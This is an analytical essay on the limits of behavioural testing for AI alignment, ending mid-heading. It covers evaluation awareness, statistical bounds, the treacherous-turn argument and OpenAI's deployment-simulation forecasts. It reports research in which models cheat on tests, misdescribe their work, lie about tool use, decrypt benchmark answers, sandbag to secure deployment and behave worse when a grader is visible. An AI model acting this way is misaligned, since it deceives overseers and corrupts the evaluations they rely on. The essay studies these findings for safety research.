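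Even without that line, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of peralice's environments. It looked so honest that peralice at first suspected that the runs marked as cheating had been misgraded, but then found that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. It also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary benchmark task that was not designed as a trap. Its good record in the traps was therefore a poor guide to its honesty elsewhere, although peralice's experiments do not establish that it behaved differently because it recognised the traps.

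The size of the effect varies widely between models. In a November 2026 comparison of ten models across 32 values, researchers gave the models cues suggesting either that someone was monitoring them or that nobody was. The gaps between the two conditions ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points. A company may also monitor a model in use, so monitoring does not always mean testing, but a model that responds to one may well respond to the other.

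In some experiments, models' reasoning about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) ran eight open models on four benchmarks and, partway through the models' reasoning, inserted or deleted sentences about being tested. Insertions had almost no effect on behaviour and deletions had a small one. When the models made such remarks spontaneously, their behaviour differed by at most 3.7 percentage points. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a scenario in which o3 reasoned more and more about oversight during training, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it had started.

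These findings are compatible with the larger effects if the remark in the reasoning is mostly a by-product. Deleting the remark doesn't change the prompt, which still contains whatever made the model suspect a test. *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace* supports this explanation. When a system prompt told Claude Opus 4.7 that safety researchers were about to review its response, the model became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests. The same prompt made the open model Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse. In the cases compared, neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning, so their refusal rates changed without any such remark.

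The same wording also shifted the two models' behaviour in opposite directions, possibly because they interpreted the reviewers' aims differently. Opus 4.7 may have taken the prompt to mean that researchers needed an answer to study, and Qwen3-235B that they were checking for refusals. The comparison cannot confirm this, but other experiments have directly examined models' guesses about a test's purpose.

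### What the model thinks the test measures

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how OpenAI's agents behaved in a safety test and in comparable real use. They chose long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Infobae reports that the test was called "Respect Warnings" and that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Hsu and Arnesen calculated the difference between each model's success rates in the test and in the real cases.

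All six models did worse in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they think someone is testing them.

Their guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded in 46.1% of runs overall, but in 61.3% of those where they worked out that the test was about respecting warnings and only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their materials. The mistake is understandable, because an agent that suspects an attack should often ignore text telling it what to do. The agent with the full server would make the same mistake if it took a genuine warning for a trick. The gap between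 test and use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

These figures alone can't show that the guess caused the behaviour. An existing inclination to ignore the warning might instead have led a model to guess that it was seeing an attack. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the agents. Telling agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective substantially raised the success rate, and stating an incorrect one substantially lowered it.

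This is good evidence that a model's idea of the objective can change what it does. But telling a model that the test measures respect for warnings is close to instructing it to respect them. A model might follow such a hint even if its own guesses about the objective usually had less influence. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the original gap was due to wrong guesses.

According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and that six models are too few for broad conclusions. The rough matching matters because if the warnings in real use were clearer or easier to follow than those in the tests, the agents would have done better in real use even if they never recognised a test. Hsu and Arnesen say only that the models' ideas about the objective "may explain" the gap. OpenAI is starting to track the gap directly.

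The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use the test to choose the more careful of two models, but not to estimate how often either would ignore a warning. That estimate matters more if the developer has promised not to release a model above a certain level of risk.

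Wrong guesses can also make a model more willing to do harm. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes its boundaries. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was about its ability. Suppressing all evaluation awareness as if it were a single quantity would therefore remove both a belief that makes the model more likely to comply and one that makes it less likely to.

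Training can make a model behave worse when it knows it is being graded, whereas most people worry that a model will behave well under observation and badly otherwise. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Many of these tasks were faulty or impossible, and mainly taught the model to cheat. In alignment tests that had nothing to do with hacking or grading, the resulting model, Hacker Opus, behaved no worse than the normal version. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to help with such plots.

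### The direction of the error

The error that recognition introduces into a test can be written as a simple formula. Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and mistakes a share f of real conversations for tests. It misbehaves at a rate of mT when it believes it is in a test and mR when it believes it is not. The measured rate of misconduct minus the real one is then

(r − f)(mT − mR)

The error is zero if the model cannot tell tests from real conversations, because r and f are then equal, or if it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If it recognises tests better than chance, r is larger than f, and the sign of the error depends on whether the model behaves better or worse when it believes it is being tested. The table gives three invented examples. In each, the model mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests.

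| Invented model | Tests recognised | Misconduct when it believes it is in a test | Misconduct otherwise | Rate in tests | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better in tests | 80% | 0% | 20% | 4% | 18% |
| Worse in tests | 80% | 20% | 0% | 16% | 2% |
| Better in tests, next version | 95% | 0% | 20% | 1% | 18% |

No fixed correction can account for evaluation awareness, even within one family of models. A developer who found the error in the "better in tests" model might multiply all later results by 4.5. For the "worse in tests" model, this would make an existing overestimate worse, raising the forecast to 72%. It would also fail for the next version of the "better in tests" model, which recognises tests more often and so gets better results in them, but behaves the same in use. The forecast would be 4.5% and the real rate 18%.

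The formula is also a simplification, because mT averages over different guesses about what a test measures. The same model may look too safe in one test and too dangerous in another. Experiments like Li and colleagues' give some idea of r and f, but developers seldom publish the difference between mT and mR, which is essentially what cheema asks Anthropic to measure. If the model recognises nearly every test, mR is especially hard to estimate before release.

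Tests of capability can also err in either direction. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a benchmark of difficult web searches and decrypted the answers. Its success on those questions therefore overstated its ability to find obscure information. A model can instead do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's scenarios, a model learns that scoring above a threshold will prevent its deployment. The rate of misconduct in this scenario rose from 1.7% late in o3's reinforcement learning to 10.8% in the released version.

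More realistic tests reduce the error by making recognition harder. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that traditional alignment tests produce signs of awareness 100 to 1,000 times as often as real use does, while replayed conversations come much closer to the real rate. But OpenAI warns that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and suspiciously convenient obstacles, so the next generation may easily identify an environment that seemed realistic to the last.

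Anthropic takes a similar view of its own tests in its 2026 Risk Report. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company concedes models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. The company also says that a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because a person told it to or by its own choice, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure, but admits that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect. It also intends to maintain parallel lines of argument.

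The Risk Report extends the concern to monitoring. Models may understand the company's oversight better than researchers think, which would reduce confidence that they cannot exploit its gaps. Observing a model in real use therefore only partly avoids the problem. Hsu and Arnesen's agents sometimes said they were in an evaluation when they were doing real work. Even a model that knows it is in real use may behave well only where it expects somebody to check. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that works with sensitive data and concludes that its actions there are less likely to be logged. Its behaviour there could differ from anything in the developer's logs.

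## How much a finite record of good behaviour can show

Even if a model could never recognise a test, its good behaviour in tests would leave some doubt, because testers can run only so many. Statistics can put a number on part of that doubt. If a system fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent of one another, the chance that it gets through n of them without failing is

(1 − p)^n

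This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A system with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower or zero.

### A prescribing pilot in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how the supervision loosens. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before the system sends it. For the next 400, the physician reviews the prescriptions weekly, after the system has sent them. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

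If the reviewers find no bad prescription among the first 100 patients, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. After 500 clean cases it is about 0.6%, which would still allow 60 bad prescriptions among the next 10,000 patients. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to the company's chief executive, but it would be alarming for a drug that can kill. An earlier Utah pilot renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review its first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no bad prescriptions, the upper bound would be 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250.

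These bounds assume that the reviewers recognise every failure. If they miss half of the bad prescriptions, the bound doubles to 6/n. The cases must also be independent and representative, like a random sample of the cases being forecast. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes eventually to offer the service to patients from the age of 13. A clean record with older patients would not come from a random sample of teenagers' cases.

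Fadul also says the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If all were clean, they would give a bound of 0.03%, a hundred times tighter than the first 100 patients could. Adding those patients to the total would hardly change the bound, but Fadul has a point when he calls them "really critically important", because live patients can show whether the test cases were representative. If the tests had overlooked a problem that affects 5% of real patients, there would be a 99% chance of seeing it at least once in the first 100. For a problem that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance would be only about 10%.

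### Failures too rare to test for

To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million cases, a developer needs about 3 million clean trials. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 had about 4,100 sessions, so this would take about 730 audits of that size. A product with ten million conversations a day would produce 3 million in about seven hours, but somebody would have to check every one. If the failure rate were one in a million, about three of those conversations would already have gone wrong.

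Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. The usual target for flight-control software was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practicable amount of testing could establish such a rate. By the 3/n rule, establishing it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written programs and combining their outputs by vote. Multiplying the programs' failure rates gives a tiny combined rate, but the calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do would also take an impracticable amount of testing.

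If an AI developer says that a model misbehaves in one task in a thousand and that a monitor misses one bad action in a thousand, the developer still cannot conclude that only one task in a million will cause harm, because a task that confuses the model may also confuse the monitor.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated that if a program has run for a certain time without failing, someone who started with no strong opinion of it should give it only about an even chance of running for as long again. Greater confidence requires other grounds, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the program.

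In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful response, instead of recording only whether it did. A prompt with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful response would almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but this method can detect the risk. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, which let them forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The method works only if the untested prompts continue the trend. Neither this method nor replaying past conversations, which has its own detection limit, would reveal a behaviour that depends on a condition missing from the sample.

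### Hypotheses that a clean record cannot separate

Bayes's theorem shows why a missing condition matters so much. It says how a record of behaviour should change the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × P(record | first hypothesis) / P(record | second hypothesis)

Suppose one hypothesis is that a model always behaves well, and another is that it behaves well until the stakes are high. A clean record in low-stakes trials is certain under both, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the record doesn't change the odds between the hypotheses. The table adds a third hypothesis, that the model misbehaves 1% of the time in every kind of situation. The starting probabilities are invented.

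| Hypothesis | Before testing | After 500 clean low-stakes trials | After 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always behaves well | 90% | 94.70% | 94.74% |
| Misbehaves in 1% of all situations | 5% | 0.03% | Practically 0 |
| Behaves well until the stakes are high | 5% | 5.26% | 5.26% |

The trials nearly rule out a model that misbehaves at random. They make one that misbehaves only under certain conditions slightly more likely than before, because nearly ruling out one possibility raises the probability of the others. The 3/n bound is still correct, but it applies only to situations like those in the sample, none of which involved high stakes.

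In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system with bad goals cooperates while it is weak, to avoid being shut down or changed, and acts on its goals once it is too strong to stop. He criticised the plan of confining an AI system and releasing it if it behaves well, because a system with bad goals would also have a reason to behave well in confinement. He added that if each smarter generation of systems caused fewer accidents than the last, this record could mislead people into believing that smarter systems are safer.

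But the odds stay fixed only if the conditional model conceals its disposition perfectly. If it slips once in 10,000 low-stakes trials, 30,000 trials will probably expose it. Testers can also simulate high stakes. Suppose each simulation has an independent one in ten chance of convincing the model that the stakes are real, and that the model misbehaves whenever it is convinced. Thirty clean simulations would then reduce the probability of the third hypothesis in the table from 5.26% to about 0.2%. It therefore matters a great deal whether models recognise tests, because if a model always recognised simulations, even a thousand clean ones would not reduce that probability.

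### Arguments that no finite evidence is enough

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks the problem cannot be solved. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he argues that nobody can reliably establish that a language model is aligned, meaning that its behaviour accords with human values. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People can put a model into an unlimited number of situations.
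2. Researchers can observe it in only a few of them, and never in one where it really has power over humanity.
3. For any good pattern of behaviour that fits the observations, infinitely many bad patterns fit them equally well.
4. Observations that fit several patterns equally well cannot show which of them the model has learned.
5. Therefore, nobody can reliably know that a model is aligned until it is too late to prevent the harm.

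Arvan illustrates the third step with two patterns. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. When Arvan wrote, both patterns fitted everything anyone had observed. That date has since passed, which rules out the second pattern, but the argument works equally well with any later date.

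Arvan slightly overstates the first step by calling the number of possible prompts uncountable. A model has a fixed vocabulary and can read only a limited amount of text, so the number is finite. This correction does not affect the argument, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10^5,000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to test.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns a similar idea into a theorem. An interaction history is a sequence of inputs and responses, and a test can produce only a finite set of them. An alignment hypothesis specifies how the model would behave in every possible history. Two hypotheses A and B are behaviourally equivalent under a test if

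P(D | A) = P(D | B)

for every set of results D that the test could produce. A hypothesis is verifiable by the test only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it in this sense.

The theorem assumes that evaluators see only a finite set of histories, that the possible hypotheses include some under which the model's behaviour depends on a signal correlated with being tested, and that at least two hypotheses agree on everything the evaluators see but disagree elsewhere. No behavioural test of this kind can then tell those two apart, because every possible result is equally probable under both.

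The third assumption comes very close to stating the conclusion, so the proof is short and hard to fault, but it leaves open how seriously to take the rival hypotheses. The theorem limits only what anyone can infer about situations the tests do not cover. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that testing is useless, that good behaviour implies deception, or that benchmarks are invalid for the situations they cover.

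A simulation in the same paper shows how large the hidden difference can be. Agents cross a grid of squares, some of which contain lava. In the tests, guardrails always line the safe route, but in deployment they are present only half the time. A robust agent avoids lava everywhere. A conditional agent takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. Across 100,000 runs each, the robust agent failed in 0.009% of tests and the conditional agent in 0.008%. In deployment, the robust agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the conditional agent in 48.381%.

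Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to follow one harmless rule when told in its instructions that it was being tested, and another when told that it was in real use. It followed both rules perfectly on new prompts, so such conditional dispositions can exist in real models. But it usually failed to follow the right rule when told the same thing in different words. A disposition this fragile is easier to expose, since a tester only has to vary the wording.

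The paper contains a more encouraging result too. If I is the information that a model's surroundings give it about whether it is being tested, measured in natural units (nats), its behaviour in tests and in deployment can differ by at most

√(2I)

The difference here is the largest gap between testing and deployment in the probability of any action or set of actions. Cues that let a model guess which setting it is in correctly 55% of the time carry about 0.005 nats of information (I), which limits the difference to 10 percentage points. Realistic tests therefore have a provable benefit. But the information I has to cover everything the model can observe, so it will be large if deployment gives the model powers that no test did. A small average difference may also come entirely from one rare catastrophe.

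Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, asks a broader question, whether any procedure at all could certify that a system is aligned. A perfect procedure would have three properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Generality: it covers every possible input and certifies every aligned system.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

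Agarwal argues that a procedure for verifying alignment can have any two of soundness, generality and speed, but never all three. Checking every possible input would be sound and general for simple networks, but would take far too long. Checking a limited range of inputs can be sound and quick, but leaves the rest unchecked. Scoring with a model trained on human preferences is quick and works for any system, but a misaligned system will sometimes pass.

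The case for this "trilemma" has three parts. First, the general problem of checking a network against a specification is NP-complete, even for simple networks and specifications, so no quick method exists unless P equals NP, which most experts believe is false, though no one has proved it. Second, for models that can reason at unlimited length, no method can always give the right answer. Third, a quick procedure can examine only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of them but differ on others.

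Swapping the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes a network's internal activity but none of its outputs. Agarwal argues that two systems with the same outputs may differ in alignment, so a procedure that judges them by what they compute will get one of them wrong. This part of the argument is much less convincing, because most of the evidence concerns systems that agree only on their training data. For example, researchers trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level, and the agents learned to run to the end whether or not the coin was there. They looked the same as coin-seeking agents in training, but behaved differently as soon as someone moved the coin. Two systems that gave the same output for every possible input would never behave differently, however long anyone used them.

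This part also conflicts with another of the theorem's conditions, that alignment depends only on what a system computes. Under that condition, two systems that compute the same thing must be equally aligned. The claim that there are three independent obstacles fails, but the main conclusion still holds because one obstacle is enough to stop a procedure from having all three properties.

Mathematical results about hard problems also have less bearing on particular models than they seem to. They show that no quick procedure gives the right answer for every system, but a developer needs to certify only one. Chip designers prove that a circuit divides correctly for far more pairs of numbers than anyone could try, partly because they design the circuits to be checkable. The greater difficulty for AI is that nobody has a formal definition of aligned behaviour to check a model against, as Agarwal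 also points out.

### Emeralds and time-limited honesty

Arvan's argument resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Call an object "grue" if somebody observes it before a certain future time and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two make opposite predictions about emeralds first observed after that time. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) treats this as a puzzle about science in general. Scientists take some hypotheses seriously and disregard others that fit the data equally well, and philosophers disagree about what justifies this.

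We can know that emeralds are green despite the puzzle. If the fourth step of Arvan's argument ruled out knowledge, it would rule out knowing nearly everything we believe about the future, including that bread will continue to nourish us. Most philosophers now accept that a person can know something without evidence that excludes every alternative. A commenter in the online discussion *ai alignment as a translation problem* similarly says that a related argument shows only that we cannot be 100% certain, much as we cannot disprove that we live in a simulation.

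Arvan's own remedy faces the same objection. He recommends using police, military and social practices to deter AI systems from misbehaving, as we do with people. But the evidence that a system responds to deterrence is also finite, and is consistent with the system responding only until next year.

Arvan goes further in the academic paper behind his article and concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because the bad patterns that fit the evidence greatly outnumber the good ones. This doesn't follow. There is a version of "grue" for every future moment, so the same reasoning would make it almost certain that emeralds will change colour. The probability that an AI model has a given pattern depends on how likely its training was to produce that pattern, not on how many patterns fit the evidence.

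Some possible patterns of bad behaviour deserve more attention than others. Fred Dretske gave a useful example in 1970. A visitor to a zoo can know that an animal is a zebra without checking that it is not a painted mule. If the visitor had read that this zoo paints its mules, looking at the animal would no longer be enough. Nobody has a reason to think that a model will start misbehaving at one particular midnight. But experiments have shown that some models behave differently when they believe they are being tested, so a developer can't dismiss the possibility that a new model does too, and needs evidence that bears on it directly.

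Training may also favour simple patterns, which neural networks often learn more readily than complicated ones, and "tell the truth" seems to need less machinery than "tell the truth until a certain date". But *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a shortcut may be simpler than the behaviour developers want. Human values are complicated, so a model might learn a rule that satisfies them on most training examples without adopting the intended goal. For instance, "say what the reader will approve of" may be simpler than "be honest and helpful", and would earn much the same rewards wherever readers can judge the answer. According to the paper, this can happen even if perfectly aligned behaviour would fit the training data better than anything else.

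Santos-Grueiro also doubts that a preference for simplicity solves the problem, because about 1,500 ordinary training examples were enough to create the small model with two rules. Training can therefore produce a conditional disposition deliberately, but this result doesn't show how often one arises unintentionally, which is what a developer needs to know.

Arvan's article in Scientific American suggests a reply to the comparison with emeralds. An emerald has nothing to gain from being grue, whereas a strategic system with bad goals has a reason to hide them until it can act on them. The article gives no figures for how often this happens, but its reasoning is sound within that limit. If a model is strategic and has bad goals, we should expect a clean record, so the record is poor evidence that the goals are absent.

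The reply doesn't show that such goals are likely. Arvan's own examples also fit poorly with successful concealment. He begins with chatbots that threatened their users, including Microsoft's "Sydney", which told a philosophy professor that it would kill him. A system skilfully hiding its hostility until it gained power probably wouldn't have done this. These cases show that training had failed to control the chatbots, and people found out quickly because nothing was hidden. Later models reason better and may conceal more, so the reply gives a reason to watch for concealment as capabilities grow, but it doesn't show that we can know nothing about a model's dispositions.

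### Records of use

A record of use is finite, like a record of tests. The finite set of histories in Santos-Grueiro's theorem could also contain every conversation a model has had with the public. Arvan says explicitly that good behaviour in early deployment cannot settle the matter. So if these arguments showed that testing gives no knowledge of dispositions, they would show the same about interaction.

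Ongoing use can still rule out some hypotheses that tests leave open. A million clean conversations that the model took to be real are strong evidence against the hypothesis that it behaves well only in tests. They are also evidence of how it behaves at every level of stakes they included. If a company has let an agent make payments of up to £10,000 for a year and it has never stolen anything, the agent is unlikely to be waiting for a chance to steal £5,000, though it might still be waiting for a chance to steal £1 million. The company could find out by raising the limit, but it would risk losing the money.

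### Evidence from inside the model

Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only behaviour, so it does not apply to evidence from inside the network. A model that behaves well until the stakes are high must contain something that responds to high stakes and something that produces the bad behaviour, while a model that always behaves well needs neither. If researchers could find such mechanisms, they could distinguish the two models before release, even if their behaviour had been identical so far.

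Such evidence can be useful even if it is inconclusive. Suppose a method finds the mechanism in 80% of models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. If the method finds nothing in the model from the table above, the probability that the model behaves well only until the stakes are high falls from 5.26% to about 1.2%, a reduction that 3 million low-stakes trials could not achieve.

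The method's error rates are hard to know. Researchers can train models to have hidden dispositions and measure how often the method finds them, but a disposition they planted deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. The mechanism behind a disposition may also be inactive in every test, and so leave no trace in the network's activity even though the weights contain it.

Arvan rejects this evidence because researchers interpret a network by observing it in a limited number of situations. That is true, but it only makes the evidence fallible. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* raises the more practical concern that explanations people can understand tend to describe general patterns and leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A researcher might correctly explain how a model usually decides whether to obey an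 instruction and still overlook a rare condition in which it decides differently.

Researchers who see promise in internal evidence are also cautious about it. Santos-Grueiro recommends it for distinguishing models that behave alike, but does not claim that current tools provide robust guarantees. Agarwal points out that a fully adequate method must give different results for any two systems that differ in alignment, and regards existing techniques as only partial progress towards this. For now, internal evidence can raise or lower a developer's confidence in a model, but it can't replace testing or monitoring.

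### Finding a disposition and excluding one

No record of good behaviour, however long, can prove that a model lacks a bad disposition, though a single failure can reveal one. If an agent deletes a company's backups and then lies about it, the company knows that the agent will do this in at least some circumstances. A million jobs without such an incident show only that the behaviour is rare or absent in jobs like those.

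A failure still needs interpreting, because the tester may have supplied most of the bad behaviour, as with the half-written threatening letter, or the judge model may have misclassified the transcript. Even a genuine failure gives a poor estimate of how often the agent fails. One failure in 1,000 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 0.0025% and 0.56%. The company may therefore know that the agent has the disposition long before it knows how strong the disposition is.

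Most developers respond to a failure by retraining the model and running the test again. If the new version passes, the developer again has only successes to rely on. The training may have removed the disposition, or it may have changed the model's behaviour only in cases that resemble the test. The latter happened when Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on dilemmas like those in which it had misbehaved. To tell the difference, the developer has to look for the same failure in situations the training did not cover.

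## Forecasting behaviour before release from past use

A developer can learn something useful before release without ruling out every possible bad disposition. It also needs to know how often a model will misbehave in ordinary ways, such as claiming to have searched the web when it hasn't, and a forecast of that can be checked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Marcus Williams, Hannah Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, tests deployment simulation, a method that makes such forecasts by replaying past real conversations with an unreleased model. It provides the best evidence so far that developers can know a good deal about a model's behaviour before anyone outside the company uses it.

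### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment meant to resemble the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
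4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, counts how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, the same grader examines real conversations with it, and the researchers compare the real rates with the forecast.

For example, a user might have asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip and then asked whether a museum is open on Mondays. The simulation keeps the conversation up to that question and has GPT-5.4 answer it. If GPT-5.4 says it has checked the museum's website but hasn't, the grader records a case of lying about tools.

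Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, starting with GPT-5 and ending with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour, of which eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others concerned dishonesty. The sample excluded business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to improve models with their data, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to part of ChatGPT's use.

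The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but those for GPT-5.4 were a stricter test. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind, although the researchers completed them after release.

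### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, one per category for each of three releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats errors as ratios.

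The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented uncertain information as certain in about 247 of every 100,000 replies, but gave unsafe help with self-harm in only about 4. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates would have predicted most of this pattern. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

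Changes are harder to forecast, and they matter more to a developer deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's existing test uses "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, both the simulation and the challenging prompts gave a prediction and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so they could not show a change in either direction.

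The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
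| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a success, since the rate had tripled and nobody could have learned this from GPT-5.2's record. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

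Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its large errors in predicting made-up facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success in predicting lies about tools. The statistical test gave p = 0.66, meaning a method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two times in three.

The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is partly a result of how the researchers divided the categories, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group. A developer also can't tell before release which categories will change most, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

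The simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts is better supported but still uncertain. The simulation gave better estimates of the rate in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they obtained it after correcting an error they found once they had seen the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before GPT-5.4's release did not significantly beat either alternative.

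The automated audit can also find misbehaviour that nobody has thought to measure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later simulation of that release showed that the audit would have found it in advance. This is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers knew of no other significant new form of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader fails to recognise a subtle kind of deception, it will miss that deception in both the simulation and real use, and the forecast will look accurate. For some categories, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to show what the model intended, and a future model's reasoning might not show this.

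### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers also took conversations from GPT-5.4's real use and replayed them with the same model. Since the model and conversations matched real use, any remaining difference had to come mainly from the environment.

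The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they ran the model through different software from what ChatGPT uses, and say they have since fixed this. GPT-5.4 was already disposed to misuse its browser, but the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which it did so.

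Changes in the conversations mattered less, at least between these closely related models. Using more recent conversations might have further reduced the error these changes caused. In a typical category, the rate varied more over the weeks for a single model than it did from one model to the next, although OpenAI also adjusted system prompts during that time. People who learn about a model by observing its use face the same difficulty, because last month's rate may no longer hold.

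### Recognition, public data and agents

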